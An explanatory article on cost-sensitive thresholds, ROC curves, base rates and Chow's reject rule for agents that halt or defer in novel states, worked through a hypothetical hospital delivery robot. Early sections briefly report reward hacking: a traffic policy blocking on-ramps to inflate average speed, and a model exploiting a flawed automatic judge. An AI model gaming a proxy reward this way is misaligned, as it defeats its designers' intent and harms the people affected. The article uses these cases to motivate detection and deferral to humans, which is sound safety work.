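# Cost-sensitive thresholds and the reject option for agents that can stop or defer

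## The decision to continue, stop or hand over, and its four outcomes

An artificial agent is a program or robot that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Many agents learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to what happens, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Eventually such an agent meets a situation unlike any in its training. It can continue, or it can stop, switch to some simpler behaviour or hand the decision to a person. In statistics, a reject option is permission to withhold a decision in return for a penalty. A cost-sensitive threshold sets how strong the evidence of trouble must be before the agent uses that option, based on how bad a needless halt or a wrong continuation would be.

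Here, a state is novel if it is unlike the situations in which the designers trained the agent and checked its reward, and familiar otherwise.

### Why a high reward is weak evidence in a novel state

A reward function returns a number even for a novel state, where nobody has checked the number. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Its terrain classifier has no category for lava, so the classifier's output is arbitrary, as is the reward computed from it, and the robot may drive straight into the lava.

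On the designer's test maps, a reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so success there cannot show which she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a written reward is only evidence of the designer's wishes, and that the robot should interpret it in the setting for which she wrote it. Their algorithm infers a range of rewards that fit the test maps about equally well and plans for the worst of them, which makes a simulated robot avoid the lava. They acknowledge that it would also make the robot avoid a pot of gold, since novelty is a reason to doubt the reward even though some novel states are harmless or good.

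In the lava example, the unfamiliar situation comes from the environment. Training can also lead an agent into unfamiliar situations, because it searches for high reward and will find errors in the reward function as well as real successes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim was a short total commute, but the reward was average speed, which tracks that aim under ordinary human driving. A policy trained on average speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true reward, in thousands, fell from −2.28 for human-like driving to −57.38. When the same training included a penalty for departing from the states and actions of human-like driving, the true reward reached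 −1.15, better than the human-like driving it started from.

More checking on typical cases does little to expose such errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple example in which a language model learns from a cheap automatic judge instead of expensive human ratings. Suppose a share ε of the model's outputs is bad, the true score of each bad output is −1 but the judge gives it γ, and the judge's scores match human ratings on all other outputs. The judge's mean squared error on typical outputs is then ε(1 + γ)². With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the error is 0.004, which would look excellent in any validation report. But enough training against the judge still makes the model produce mostly bad outputs.

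The agent would not need to stop if it could always repair its mistakes later. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start from mistakes it cannot repair, such as a crash, which good driving afterwards does not undo. They propose that an agent should recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a mentor what to do. They add that it must recognise these situations accurately, or it will ask far too often.

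### From state to fallback

The agent observes its current state, and a detector turns the observation into a novelty score, which is meant to be higher when the state is novel. A score above a threshold set in advance raises an alarm. The alarm triggers the fallback, which may be a full stop, a slower pace, a simpler controller or a request for help.

Detectors differ in what they measure. Among the eight that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compare, one computes the distance between the current state and the average familiar state, after allowing for the ordinary spread of each variable. Another, PEDM, learns to predict the next state from the present state and action, and its score is the error of the best of several sampled predictions. It can therefore pick up a fault that changes how the world responds while leaving each single observation looking normal. ("OOD"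 stands for "out-of-distribution", the usual technical term for novel.)

Most of the eight detectors in the benchmark set their threshold at a high percentile of the scores from clean (fault-free) runs. PEDM uses the highest score in a held-out set of clean data. Both rules are based only on familiar states. They limit needless halts but don't account for how rare novel states are or how serious a miss would be.

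### Four outcomes and two costs

The state is either familiar or novel, and the agent either continues or halts, where "halt" means any fallback. This gives four outcomes, each with its own cost.

| | The agent continues | The agent halts |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar state** | Ordinary work: cost C_FC | False alarm, or needless halt: cost C_FH |
| **Novel state** | Miss, or unflagged novel state: cost C_NC | Justified halt: cost C_NH |

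The agent has no say in which row it is in. It chooses a column, so what matters is the difference between the two cells of a row:

- the false-alarm cost, c_F = C_FH − C_FC, is the extra cost of halting rather than continuing in a familiar state;
- the miss cost, c_M = C_NC − C_NH, is the extra cost of continuing rather than halting in a novel state.

If a novel state causes some damage whatever the agent does, that damage appears in both cells of the lower row and cancels out of c_M. Lava and pots of gold both count as novel, so c_M is an average over all the novel states the agent might meet.

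Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, set up the same table for classifiers that can predict a label or decline to. They assume only that predicting on a novel input costs more than declining, so c_M is positive. They also concede that the costs are hard to set in practice, because the quantities often come in different physical units. For example, someone has to decide how to weigh minutes of delay against broken equipment.

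Neither error is harmless. An agent that fails to notice a shift in its conditions keeps acting in conditions it was not trained for, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. Halting needlessly leaves work undone that the agent could have done well.

An imaginary hospital delivery robot illustrates these quantities. It carries medicines and linen between wards, and its reward adds points for prompt deliveries and deducts points for collisions with people, walls and furniture. During building works, a temporary oxygen hose lies across the corridor. Rolling over a hose does not count as a collision, so the robot can do this, deliver on time and still earn a high reward.

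The unit of cost is one needless halt, in which the robot waits until a porter comes to look, so c_F = 1. The hospital sets c_M = 500, meaning it would accept 500 needless halts to prevent one miss. Cell costs of 0 for ordinary work, 1 for either kind of halt and 501 for a miss would give these two differences, as would many others. One decision in 1,000 falls in a novel state. The robot's novelty score is normally distributed, with mean 0 in familiar states, mean 3 in novel ones and standard deviation 1 in both.

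### Error rates and probabilities

The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar states that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of novel states that trigger none. The base rate, π, is the share of all states met in use that are novel, which is 0.001 for the robot. Because the two error rates have different denominators, the percentages alone are a poor guide to how many false alarms and misses the hospital will see.

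With an illustrative threshold of 2, the robot's false-alarm rate is 2.3% and its miss rate is 15.9%. Over 100,000 decisions, it meets 100 novel states, halts in about 84 of them and continues in the other 16. It also meets 99,900 familiar states and halts needlessly in about 2,270. Only about 3.6% of its halts are therefore in novel states, even though it halts in just 2.3% of familiar ones.

The likelihood ratio measures what an observation contributes: how many times more probable it is in novel states than in familiar ones. For the robot, dividing the bell curve for novel states by the one for familiar states gives a likelihood ratio of exp(3x − 4.5) at a score of x. A score of 1.5, halfway between the two means, has a ratio of 1 and so favors neither kind of state. A score of 3, the average for a novel state, has a ratio of about 90.

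The posterior probability is the probability that the state is novel, given the observation. The simplest way to calculate it is to multiply the prior odds, which come from the base rate, by the likelihood ratio. Before any observation, the odds of novelty are 1 to 999. A score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of 90, which raises the odds to roughly 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. So even when the score is typical of novel states, the robot is probably in a familiar one.

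A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it assigns many states an 8% probability of being novel, about 8% of them turn out to be novel. Raw novelty scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an observation and rebuilds it, and the reconstruction error is the novelty score. Mittag and colleagues warn in their benchmark against reading this score as a probability, because a flexible autoencoder can rebuild some novel inputs very well. Engineers also speak of "calibrating" a threshold on clean data, but they only mean choosing the threshold using that data, which doesn't turn scores into probabilities.

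### The ROC curve

Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Lowering it does the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, is the complete list of the error pairs that a detector offers as the threshold moves. It comes from signal detection theory, where it described how well a receiver could pick out a signal from noise, and it plots the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate. Choosing a threshold means choosing one point on the curve. These are some of the pairs open to the robot:

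| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50.0% |

A better detector gives a better list of pairs. Costs and the base rate don't affect this list, but they determine which pair is best. The next section derives the formula for choosing it.

Researchers often reduce the whole curve to the area under it, the AUROC. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines this as the probability that a randomly drawn novel case scores higher than a randomly drawn familiar one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The robot's detector has an AUROC of 0.983, which is a little optimistic. When Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, the best detector averaged 0.958. To catch 95% of the anomalous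 time steps, it had to flag 12.8% of the clean ones, while the robot's would flag 8.8%.

A single number for the whole curve can hide poor performance at a particular threshold. In the survey's experiments on artificial networks, a detector with an AUROC of 61.1%, clearly better than guessing, let through 91.6% of the novel cases when its threshold was set to keep 95% of the familiar ones. Results also depend heavily on the kind of novelty. On a simulated moon lander in the *OOD-RL-Bench* tests, the best detector for noisy sensors reached an AUROC of 0.999, while the best for a fault that distorted motion only when the main engine fired reached 0.636. The delivery robot would likewise have one curve for a hose on the floor and another for a failed wheel motor, so using a single bell curve for all its novel states is a simplification.

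Scores can drift upwards during a normal run, so comparing late anomalous scores with early clean ones can make a detector look better than it is. In the lander tests, one detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on the raw scores but 0.54 against clean scores from the same moments.

### When a "false positive" is a miss

Before reusing published error rates, readers should check which class the researchers call positive. In medicine and in alarm systems, "positive" means that the thing looked for is present, so a false positive is a false alarm. Much research on out-of-distribution detection instead calls familiar inputs positive, as Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) do in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They report that their method cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% at a true positive rate of 95%. These false positives are missed unfamiliar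 images, and the false-alarm rate, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, is 5%. Franc and colleagues follow the same convention, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses it.

Other researchers use the same abbreviation but count novel inputs as positive. In *What Information Matters?* (2026), "FPR95" is the share of familiar samples wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones, and both papers by Mittag and colleagues use it the same way. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, counts novel images as positive but sets the threshold where 95% of familiar images pass. Under that definition, the false positive rate would always be 5%, so the reported figure is presumably the share of novel images wrongly accepted as familiar.

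The delivery robot's "FPR at 95% TPR" is 8.8% whichever class is treated as positive, because its two bell curves have the same width, but the threshold and the error rates differ. If novel states are the positive class, the threshold is 1.36, and the robot halts needlessly in 8.8% of familiar states and misses 5% of novel ones. If familiar states are the positive class, the threshold is 1.64, and it halts needlessly in 5% of familiar states and misses 8.8% of novel ones. The hospital loses 500 units per miss, so it would want to know which convention the figure uses.

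## How costs and base rates fix the alarm threshold

An ROC curve contains many pairs of error rates, and the hospital has to pick one. Statisticians compare the pairs by their Bayes risk, which is the average cost per decision, with each possible cost weighted by how often the agent will incur it. For a given detector, the threshold with the lowest Bayes risk depends only on the base rate and the ratio of the two costs.

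### From average cost to a threshold

Suppose the agent has observed a score, and the posterior probability that its state is novel is p. If it continues, it can expect to pay (1 − p)·C_FC + p·C_NC. If it halts, it can expect to pay (1 − p)·C_FH + p·C_NH. Subtracting the cost of halting from the cost of continuing gives the expected saving from a halt:

p·c_M − (1 − p)·c_F

The agent should halt when this is positive, which happens when

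p > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

If an agent takes the action with the lower expected cost at each score, no other rule based on the same score can have a lower Bayes risk, because the Bayes risk is the average of those expected costs over all scores.

The same condition in odds is p/(1 − p) > c_F/c_M. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds, π/(1 − π), times the likelihood ratio, the agent should halt when

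likelihood ratio > [(1 − π)/π] · (c_F/c_M).

Only the left side depends on the observation. The right side is a constant that the designer can work out before the agent moves.

Nowak (2011), in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, also derives this inequality, but starts from the average cost of an arbitrary rule and assigns each possible observation to whichever decision adds less to that cost. His derivation assumes that both probability distributions are known exactly, which is a large assumption for novel states because the designer has usually seen few of them.

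Both costs must also be positive. If halting cost less than continuing even in familiar states, the agent should always halt, and if continuing cost less even in novel ones, it should never halt. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) calls these the "reasonableness" conditions.

A single threshold on the likelihood ratio can correspond to more than one threshold on the score. Schniter (2002) warns in *Hypothesis Testing* that the alarm region may consist of several separate pieces. Suppose the robot's novel scores still averaged 3 but had a standard deviation of 2. Very low scores would then also be more typical of novel states than of familiar ones. With the hospital's costs and base rate, the robot should halt when the score is above 1.77 or below −3.77. When the two standard deviations are equal, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so one threshold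 is enough.

### Wald, signal detection and machine learning

The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. He set out a general theory of statistical decisions, covering both estimation and hypothesis testing, in a 1939 paper and completed it in a 1950 book, according to *Abraham Wald* (International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008). The book, *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), derives the likelihood-ratio rule for two hypotheses with unequal losses. It also proves that for any rule that does not compare the likelihood ratio with a constant, some rule that does is at least as good on both error rates and better on one.

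Any sensible threshold is the best one for some combination of costs and base rate, so designers who would rather not assign costs still do so implicitly when they choose a threshold. If the designer sets the robot's alarm at the 99th percentile of the scores in familiar states, the threshold is 2.33, where the likelihood ratio is about 12. With one state in 1,000 novel, that threshold is right only if a miss costs about 84 times as much as a needless halt. At the 95th percentile, a miss would have to cost about 650 times as much. An engineer who moves from the 99th percentile to the 95th therefore raises the implied relative cost of a miss almost eightfold, perhaps without noticing.

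Signal detection theory grew out of this work in the 1950s and applied it to radar-like problems and to human perception. David Green and John Swets's 1966 book on the subject compares human observers with an ideal one who knows the prior probabilities and the payoffs. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the ideal observer's threshold for two bell curves of equal width. If d′ is the distance between their means in standard deviations and k is the critical likelihood ratio, the threshold is

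d′/2 + ln(k)/d′.

The logarithm turns the product of the prior odds and the cost ratio into a sum, so each moves the threshold separately. Landy's example is airport baggage screening. Bombs are very rare, which raises the amount of evidence needed for an alarm, but missing one is a disaster, which lowers it. He adds that people seem to be bad at choosing a threshold when the prior probabilities are far from even, which is a good reason to calculate it.

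In machine learning, a classifier often estimates p directly, and Elkan explains how to act on that estimate when the two errors have different costs. He stresses that the best action may treat the less probable possibility as true. For example, a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. He recommends training the classifier on the data as they are, then applying the costs to its probabilities. The developers of scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, cite him in an example that tunes a classifier's cut-off to a table of business costs.

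### The hospital robot's threshold

The robot has c_F = 1, c_M = 500 and π = 0.001, so it should halt when the probability of novelty exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%. The critical likelihood ratio is 999/500, or about 2.0.

Landy's formula starts from a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the robot's two means. The rarity of novel states raises this by ln(999)/3 = 2.30, and the seriousness of a miss lowers it by ln(500)/3 = 2.07. At the resulting threshold of 1.73, the false-alarm rate is 4.2% and the miss rate is 10.2%.

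The average cost per decision, beyond what a robot that always recognised novel states would pay, is

(1 − π)·c_F·(false-alarm rate) + π·c_M·(miss rate),

which comes to 0.042 + 0.051 = 0.093. The table compares this with other choices.

| Threshold | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.251 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.079 | 0.102 |
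| 1.73 | 0.042 | 0.051 | 0.093 |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Always halt | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |

The detector cuts the hospital's losses by more than four-fifths compared with a robot that never halts. A robot that always halts would lose the hospital more than one that never does.

### The same choice on the ROC curve

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and the ratio of the first increase to the second is the slope of the ROC curve. This slope equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold, because each rate rises in proportion to the height of its bell curve there. Lowering the threshold reduces expected cost as long as the slope exceeds [(1 − π)/π]·(c_F/c_M), so the designer should stop where the two are equal.

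The robot's error rates illustrate this. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 adds 34 percentage points of detection and 2 points of false alarms, a slope of about 16, so the change is well worth making. Lowering it from 2 to 1.5 has a slope of 2.1, and the hospital roughly breaks even. From 1.5 to 1 the slope is 0.5, and the hospital would be worse off.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, represent error costs and base rates as a family of parallel straight lines across the ROC diagram. All points on one line have the same expected cost, and lines nearer the top left corner have a lower one. The best operating point is where the lowest-cost line that reaches the ROC curve touches it. In one of their examples, negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one. The lines then have a slope of 5 if both errors cost the same, and 1/5 if a miss costs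 25 times as much as a false alarm.

A measured ROC curve often has dents, and a designer who matches the slope there could choose a poor point. Provost and Fawcett therefore use the curve's convex hull, the tightest boundary over the curve that has no dents, and prove that some point on it always has the lowest expected cost. One hull can also be drawn over the curves of several detectors. A detector whose curve never touches that hull is not the best choice under any costs or base rate.

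### Why most of the robot's alarms are false

Over 100,000 decisions at the optimal threshold, the robot halts in about 90 of the 100 novel states and halts needlessly about 4,170 times. Only 2.1% of its alarms are true, so a porter answering them would find, on average, one real problem in every 47 calls.

Raising the threshold would make things worse. At a threshold of 2, the robot would make about 1,900 fewer needless halts, and 3.6% of its alarms would be true. But it would also miss between five and six more novel states, adding about 2,800 units of cost, so the hospital would lose about 900 units overall. For half the alarms to be true, the threshold would have to be about 3.39. The robot would then miss 65% of novel states, and the average cost would be 0.326, three and a half times the minimum.

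The share of true alarms does determine whether alarms are worth acting on at all. They are if the share exceeds c_F/(c_F + c_M), which is 0.2% for the robot. The actual share is 2.1%, about ten times higher, but this is an average over weak and strong alarms. Among alarms exactly at the threshold, only one in 501 is true, and for those the hospital is indifferent between halting and continuing.

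The share of alarms that are true is a misleading measure of the detector itself, because it also depends on the base rate. If novel states became ten times as common, the share would rise from 2% to 18% with the same detector and threshold.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 makes a third of the alarms false. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, similar to the robot's share. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness and has to be below about 1 in 100,000.

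His arithmetic is right, and rarity does raise the best threshold. With the same costs, if only 2 in 100,000 of the robot's states were novel, its best threshold would be 3.03 and its false-alarm rate 0.12%. But his arithmetic doesn't determine the required false-alarm rate, because it leaves out the costs. An installation with 100 false alarms and two true ones a day is better off investigating them all if an undetected intrusion costs more than 50 needless investigations. Requiring each alarm to be more likely true than false makes sense when the two errors cost about the same.

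Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticise required false-alarm levels, including Axelsson's, for this reason and propose using expected cost instead. Their example uses the same cost ratio as the robot's, 500 to 1. The detector has five settings and resembles one from a 1998 evaluation in which 43 of 660,000 network sessions were attempted intrusions. The best setting detects 72% of intrusions with a false-alarm rate of 15 in 100,000, fifteen times Axelsson's limit. By these figures, about a quarter of its alarms would be true. Its expected cost is 0.009 per session, compared with 0.033 for ignoring all intrusions.

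Ulvila and Gaffney also find base rates at which this detector is useless. If fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion, ignoring every alarm minimizes expected cost. If more than 0.7% are, treating every session as an intrusion does. Between those rates, using the detector reduces expected cost, though the best setting varies with the base rate.

Axelsson also justified his limit by assuming that a single security officer with other duties would learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. If he is right, each false alarm also makes the officer less likely to respond to later alarms, and a fixed c_F leaves out that cost.

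This effect could reverse the conclusion. Suppose the hospital's porters get so used to false alarms that they properly inspect only one halt in ten and wave the robot on otherwise. At the threshold of 1.73, the average cost would then be about 0.497, almost the same as having no detector. If the porters inspected every halt at the threshold of 3.39, where half the alarms are true, the average cost would be 0.326, making that threshold the better choice. The low-precision threshold is therefore best when the response to an alarm doesn't depend on how many came before it, as with an automatic stop. Where a person has to respond, the hospital needs to know how that person's attention changes with the share of false alarms.

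### Wrong costs and wrong base rates

The hospital is unlikely to know that a miss is exactly 500 times as costly as a needless halt. Since the threshold depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio, moderate errors in that ratio raise the average cost only slightly. If the designer sets c_M to 250 or 1,000 when it is actually 500, the threshold moves to 1.96 or 1.50, and the average cost rises by about 8%.

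Larger errors in c_M raise the cost more. A designer who believes c_M is 100 sets the threshold at 2.27. The false-alarm rate falls to 1.2%, but the miss rate rises to 23%, and the hospital's cost per decision rises from 0.093 to 0.128. A designer who believes c_M is 2,500 sets the threshold at 1.19, and the cost is 0.134. A fivefold error in either direction therefore raises the cost roughly 40% above the minimum, but the cost is still far lower than that of never halting.

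Provost and Fawcett suggest translating a range of plausible costs into a range of slopes on the ROC diagram. In one example, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, a miss costs between $200 and $250, and the slope lies between 1/5 and 1/2. It is worth finding out more about the costs only if slopes within the range lead to different detectors, rather than to nearly the same point on the diagram.

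Errors in the base rate have almost the same effect as errors in the cost of a miss, because for rare events the threshold depends on the product π·c_M. A designer who thinks one state in 5,000 is novel, when one in 1,000 is, also ends up with a threshold of 2.27 and a cost of 0.128.

The base rate is more likely to change after the designer has set the threshold. During building works, the share of novel states might rise from 0.1% to 1%. If the robot kept its threshold of 1.73, its average cost would be 0.55. Lowering the threshold to 0.96 would reduce that to 0.27.

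The base rate in the training data can cause a worse mistake. Designers often train a detector on equal numbers of familiar and novel examples, since novel ones would otherwise be too scarce to learn from. The detector's probabilities are then correct only where half of all states are novel. At a score of 1.73, it would give a 67% probability of novelty, while the true probability in the hospital is 0.2%. If the designer applied the threshold of 1/501 to the uncorrected probabilities, the robot would halt in 72% of familiar states, and the average cost of 0.72 would be higher than with the detector switched off.

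Elkan gives a formula for the correction, which amounts to dividing the detector's posterior odds by the prior odds in the training data and multiplying by the prior odds in use. This relies on the assumption that only the proportions of the two classes have changed and each class still looks the same. Building works could easily violate that assumption, since they bring new kinds of obstacle as well as more of them.

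A designer who knows the base rate π only roughly can use the average of its plausible values, because the expected cost of a fixed threshold is linear in π. If the hospital thinks the base rate is equally likely to be 0.0002 or 0.0018, it should act as though it were 0.001 and keep the threshold at 1.73. The same holds for an uncertain c_M. When both are uncertain and tend to rise together, as they would if the busiest building sites were also the most dangerous, the designer should average the product π·c_M, not each factor separately.

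### The minimax threshold

Wald wrote that in many problems prior probabilities may not exist, and that where they do exist the experimenter usually doesn't know them. His alternative was the minimax rule, which minimizes the worst possible expected cost.

For an agent that halts or continues, the expected cost is a weighted average of two numbers: c_F times the false-alarm rate, which is the cost in familiar states, and c_M times the miss rate, which is the cost in novel ones. The worst base rate puts all the weight on the larger number. Raising the threshold increases the second and reduces the first, so the worst case is mildest where they are equal:

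c_F · (false-alarm rate) = c_M · (miss rate).

The minimax threshold gives the same expected cost at every base rate. Wald shows that the minimax rule is also the Bayes rule for the "least favorable" base rate, the one at which the best threshold's expected cost is highest.

The robot's minimax threshold is about −0.07. With this threshold, the robot halts needlessly in 53% of familiar states and misses about one novel state in 950, so its average cost is 0.53 at every base rate. The threshold would be optimal if 18% of all states were novel. At the true base rate of 0.1%, its average cost is nearly six times that of the optimal threshold and slightly higher than that of never halting. The hospital would incur this extra cost to guard against base rates it has no reason to expect.

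The minimax threshold also depends on which costs the designer counts. The figures above include only the extra cost of errors, following Wald's convention that a correct decision costs nothing. If the hospital also assigned a cost of one unit to each justified halt, novel states would cost at least one unit whatever the robot did, while familiar states would never cost more than one. The minimax robot would then always halt. The Bayes threshold doesn't have this problem, because a cost common to both actions cancels out of c_M.

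A rough upper limit on the base rate removes most of the excess caution, so the hospital doesn't need to know the exact rate. If it is confident that no more than one state in 200 is novel, the worst case is a base rate of one in 200, and the minimax threshold is the Bayes threshold for that rate, 1.19. The expected cost per decision is 0.204 if the base rate is one in 200. If it is one in 1,000, the expected cost is 0.134, which is 0.041 more than with the Bayes threshold for that rate.

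## Chow's reject rule and its extension to novel inputs

An agent can also go wrong in a familiar state, when it can't tell which of several familiar things it is looking at. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, used Wald's theory to treat this as a decision problem. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) considered machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A read head turns each character into a series of voltages, which worn print and electrical noise distort. The machine can either name the character or reject it, in which case someone rescans the document or inspects it by hand. Chow considered unnoticed errors the most serious outcome, so he asked when avoiding a possible error justifies the extra work of a rejection.

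### When to decline an answer

Suppose the machine knows the probability of each class (here, each possible character) given what it has observed, and let m be the highest of these probabilities. A correct answer costs c_c, a rejection c_r and an error c_e, in increasing order. If the machine names the most probable class, it is right with probability m, so the expected cost is m·c_c + (1 − m)·c_e. A rejection costs c_r whatever the true class. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

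(1 − m)·(c_e − c_c) > c_r − c_c.

Dividing by c_e − c_c gives Chow's rule, which is to reject when

m < 1 − t, where t = (c_r − c_c)/(c_e − c_c).

The threshold t is the highest probability of error that the machine should accept. It has the same form as the halting threshold c_F/(c_F + c_M), with "the answer is wrong" in place of "the state is novel". Chow also proved that no other rule with the same reject rate has a lower error rate.

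Suppose the delivery robot detects an obstacle with its camera and has to label it as a person, a trolley or a closed door. The robot waits for people, steers round trolleys and signals closed doors to open. In units of one needless halt, the loss is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a halt and 10 for a wrong label. Then t = 0.1, and the robot should halt whenever its highest class probability is below 0.9.

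| Person | Trolley | Door | Expected cost of the best label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.3 | Label it a trolley |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.5 | Halt |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 5.5 | Halt |

With three classes, the highest probability is always at least one third, so if a halt cost more than two thirds as much as a wrong label, the robot would do better to choose the most probable class every time.

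Chow's 1957 formulation allows for some mistakes being worse than others. He remarks that reading a four as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a nine. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the rule, which is to calculate the expected cost of each possible answer and reject if even the smallest exceeds the cost of rejecting. Suppose mistaking a person for a trolley costs 50, the opposite mistake costs 2, and the robot gives "trolley" a probability of 0.92 and "person" 0.08. The expected cost is 4 for answering "trolley" and 1.84 for answering "person", while "door" is certain to be wrong. Even 1.84 exceeds the cost of halting, so the robot should halt, although its highest probability is above 0.9.

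### Calculating the error rate from the reject rate

Thirteen years later, Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, showed that a designer can work out how often the machine errs without identifying a single error. Let R(t) be the share of patterns that the machine rejects at threshold t, and E(t) the share that it answers wrongly. If the designer raises t very slightly, the machine accepts a few more patterns. Each of these has a highest class probability of almost exactly 1 − t, so a fraction t of them will be errors. The error rate therefore rises by t times the fall in the reject rate. Adding up these small increases from zero gives

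E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s),

where the minus sign is there because R falls as the threshold rises.

Suppose the robot meets 1,000 obstacles, and its highest class probability is 0.99 for 800 of them, 0.95 for 100, 0.8 for 60 and 0.6 for 40. As t rises from 0 to 0.1, the reject rate falls by 0.8 at t = 0.01 and by another 0.1 at t = 0.05. Multiplying each fall by the t at which it occurs gives an error rate of 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.013. The robot should mislabel about 13 obstacles and halt at 100, at a total cost of 230. If it labelled everything, it would make about 41 errors, at a cost of 410.

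This appealed to Chow because checking the machine's answers for errors is slow and expensive, while counting its rejects is easy. He also suggested testing the designer's assumptions by comparing the error–reject curve they predict with the observed one.

The same argument shows that the error rate can never exceed t, since every accepted pattern has at most that probability of being wrong. It also shows that the slope of the error–reject curve is −t, so the first rejections prevent the most errors and later ones prevent fewer. Even the first rejections rarely prevent one error each. For two equally common classes with bell curves of equal width, the machine should reject a band around the midpoint between the means. If the means are three standard deviations apart and t = 0.1, this band extends 0.73 standard deviations to either side. The error rate falls from 6.7% to 1.3%, but the machine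 rejects 20.9% of patterns, about three quarters of which it would have answered correctly.

All of this assumes that the class probabilities are right. When they are, the error rate calculated from rejects varies less than one found by counting errors on the same number of labelled cases. A bound in Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, implies that its variance is less than half as large when there are two classes. But when Fukunaga and Kessell estimated the bell curves from samples, the error rate calculated from the rejects was too low. How well the method worked depended on the ratio of samples to measured variables.

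### Why a strange input can get a confident answer

Chow assumed that the prior probabilities of the known classes add up to 1, so every input belongs to one of them. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class by multiplying the input's density under that class by the class's prior, then dividing by the sum of these products over all the classes. When an input is very improbable under every class, all the products are tiny, but one of them can still make up nearly all of the sum, which gives that class a probability close to 1.

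If the two bell curves have means of 0 and 3, a measurement of 30 lies 27 standard deviations from the nearer mean, so in practice neither class would ever produce it. Yet the odds in favour of the second class are exp(85.5) to 1. Chow's rule rejects inputs between the classes, where they overlap, so it accepts this one.

The robot has the same problem with the oxygen hose. Its three probabilities add up to 1 even though the hose is not a person, a trolley or a door. If the hose looks slightly more like part of a trolley than anything else, "trolley" might get 0.99, and the robot would act on that label. The error calculation would not reveal the problem, because it would give this answer a 1% chance of being wrong. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, warned that classifiers working on real data easily encounter samples very different from their training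 data.

### Adding a term for novelty

Franc and colleagues assume that a share π of inputs is novel and that no label is right for them. They add three costs to the ordinary loss for mislabelling a familiar input:

- ε1 is the loss from rejecting a familiar input;
- ε2 is the loss from giving a novel input a label;
- ε3 is the loss from rejecting a novel input.

Two functions of the input x complete the model. The first, r(x), is the expected loss of the best label if the input is familiar. The second, g(x), is the likelihood ratio p_N(x)/p_F(x), where p_N and p_F are the densities of novel and familiar inputs. The expected loss from accepting x is then proportional to

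(1 − π)·p_F(x)·r(x) + π·p_N(x)·ε2,

and the expected loss from rejecting it is proportional to

(1 − π)·p_F(x)·ε1 + π·p_N(x)·ε3.

Subtracting the ε3 term from both and dividing by (1 − π)·p_F(x) gives the rule, which is to reject when

r(x) + (ε2 − ε3)·[π/(1 − π)]·g(x) > ε1.

If π is zero, the second term vanishes, leaving Chow's rule. The difference ε2 − ε3 is the miss cost c_M. The false-alarm cost is ε1 − r(x), which now varies with the input because the agent gives up little by rejecting an input it would probably have got wrong.

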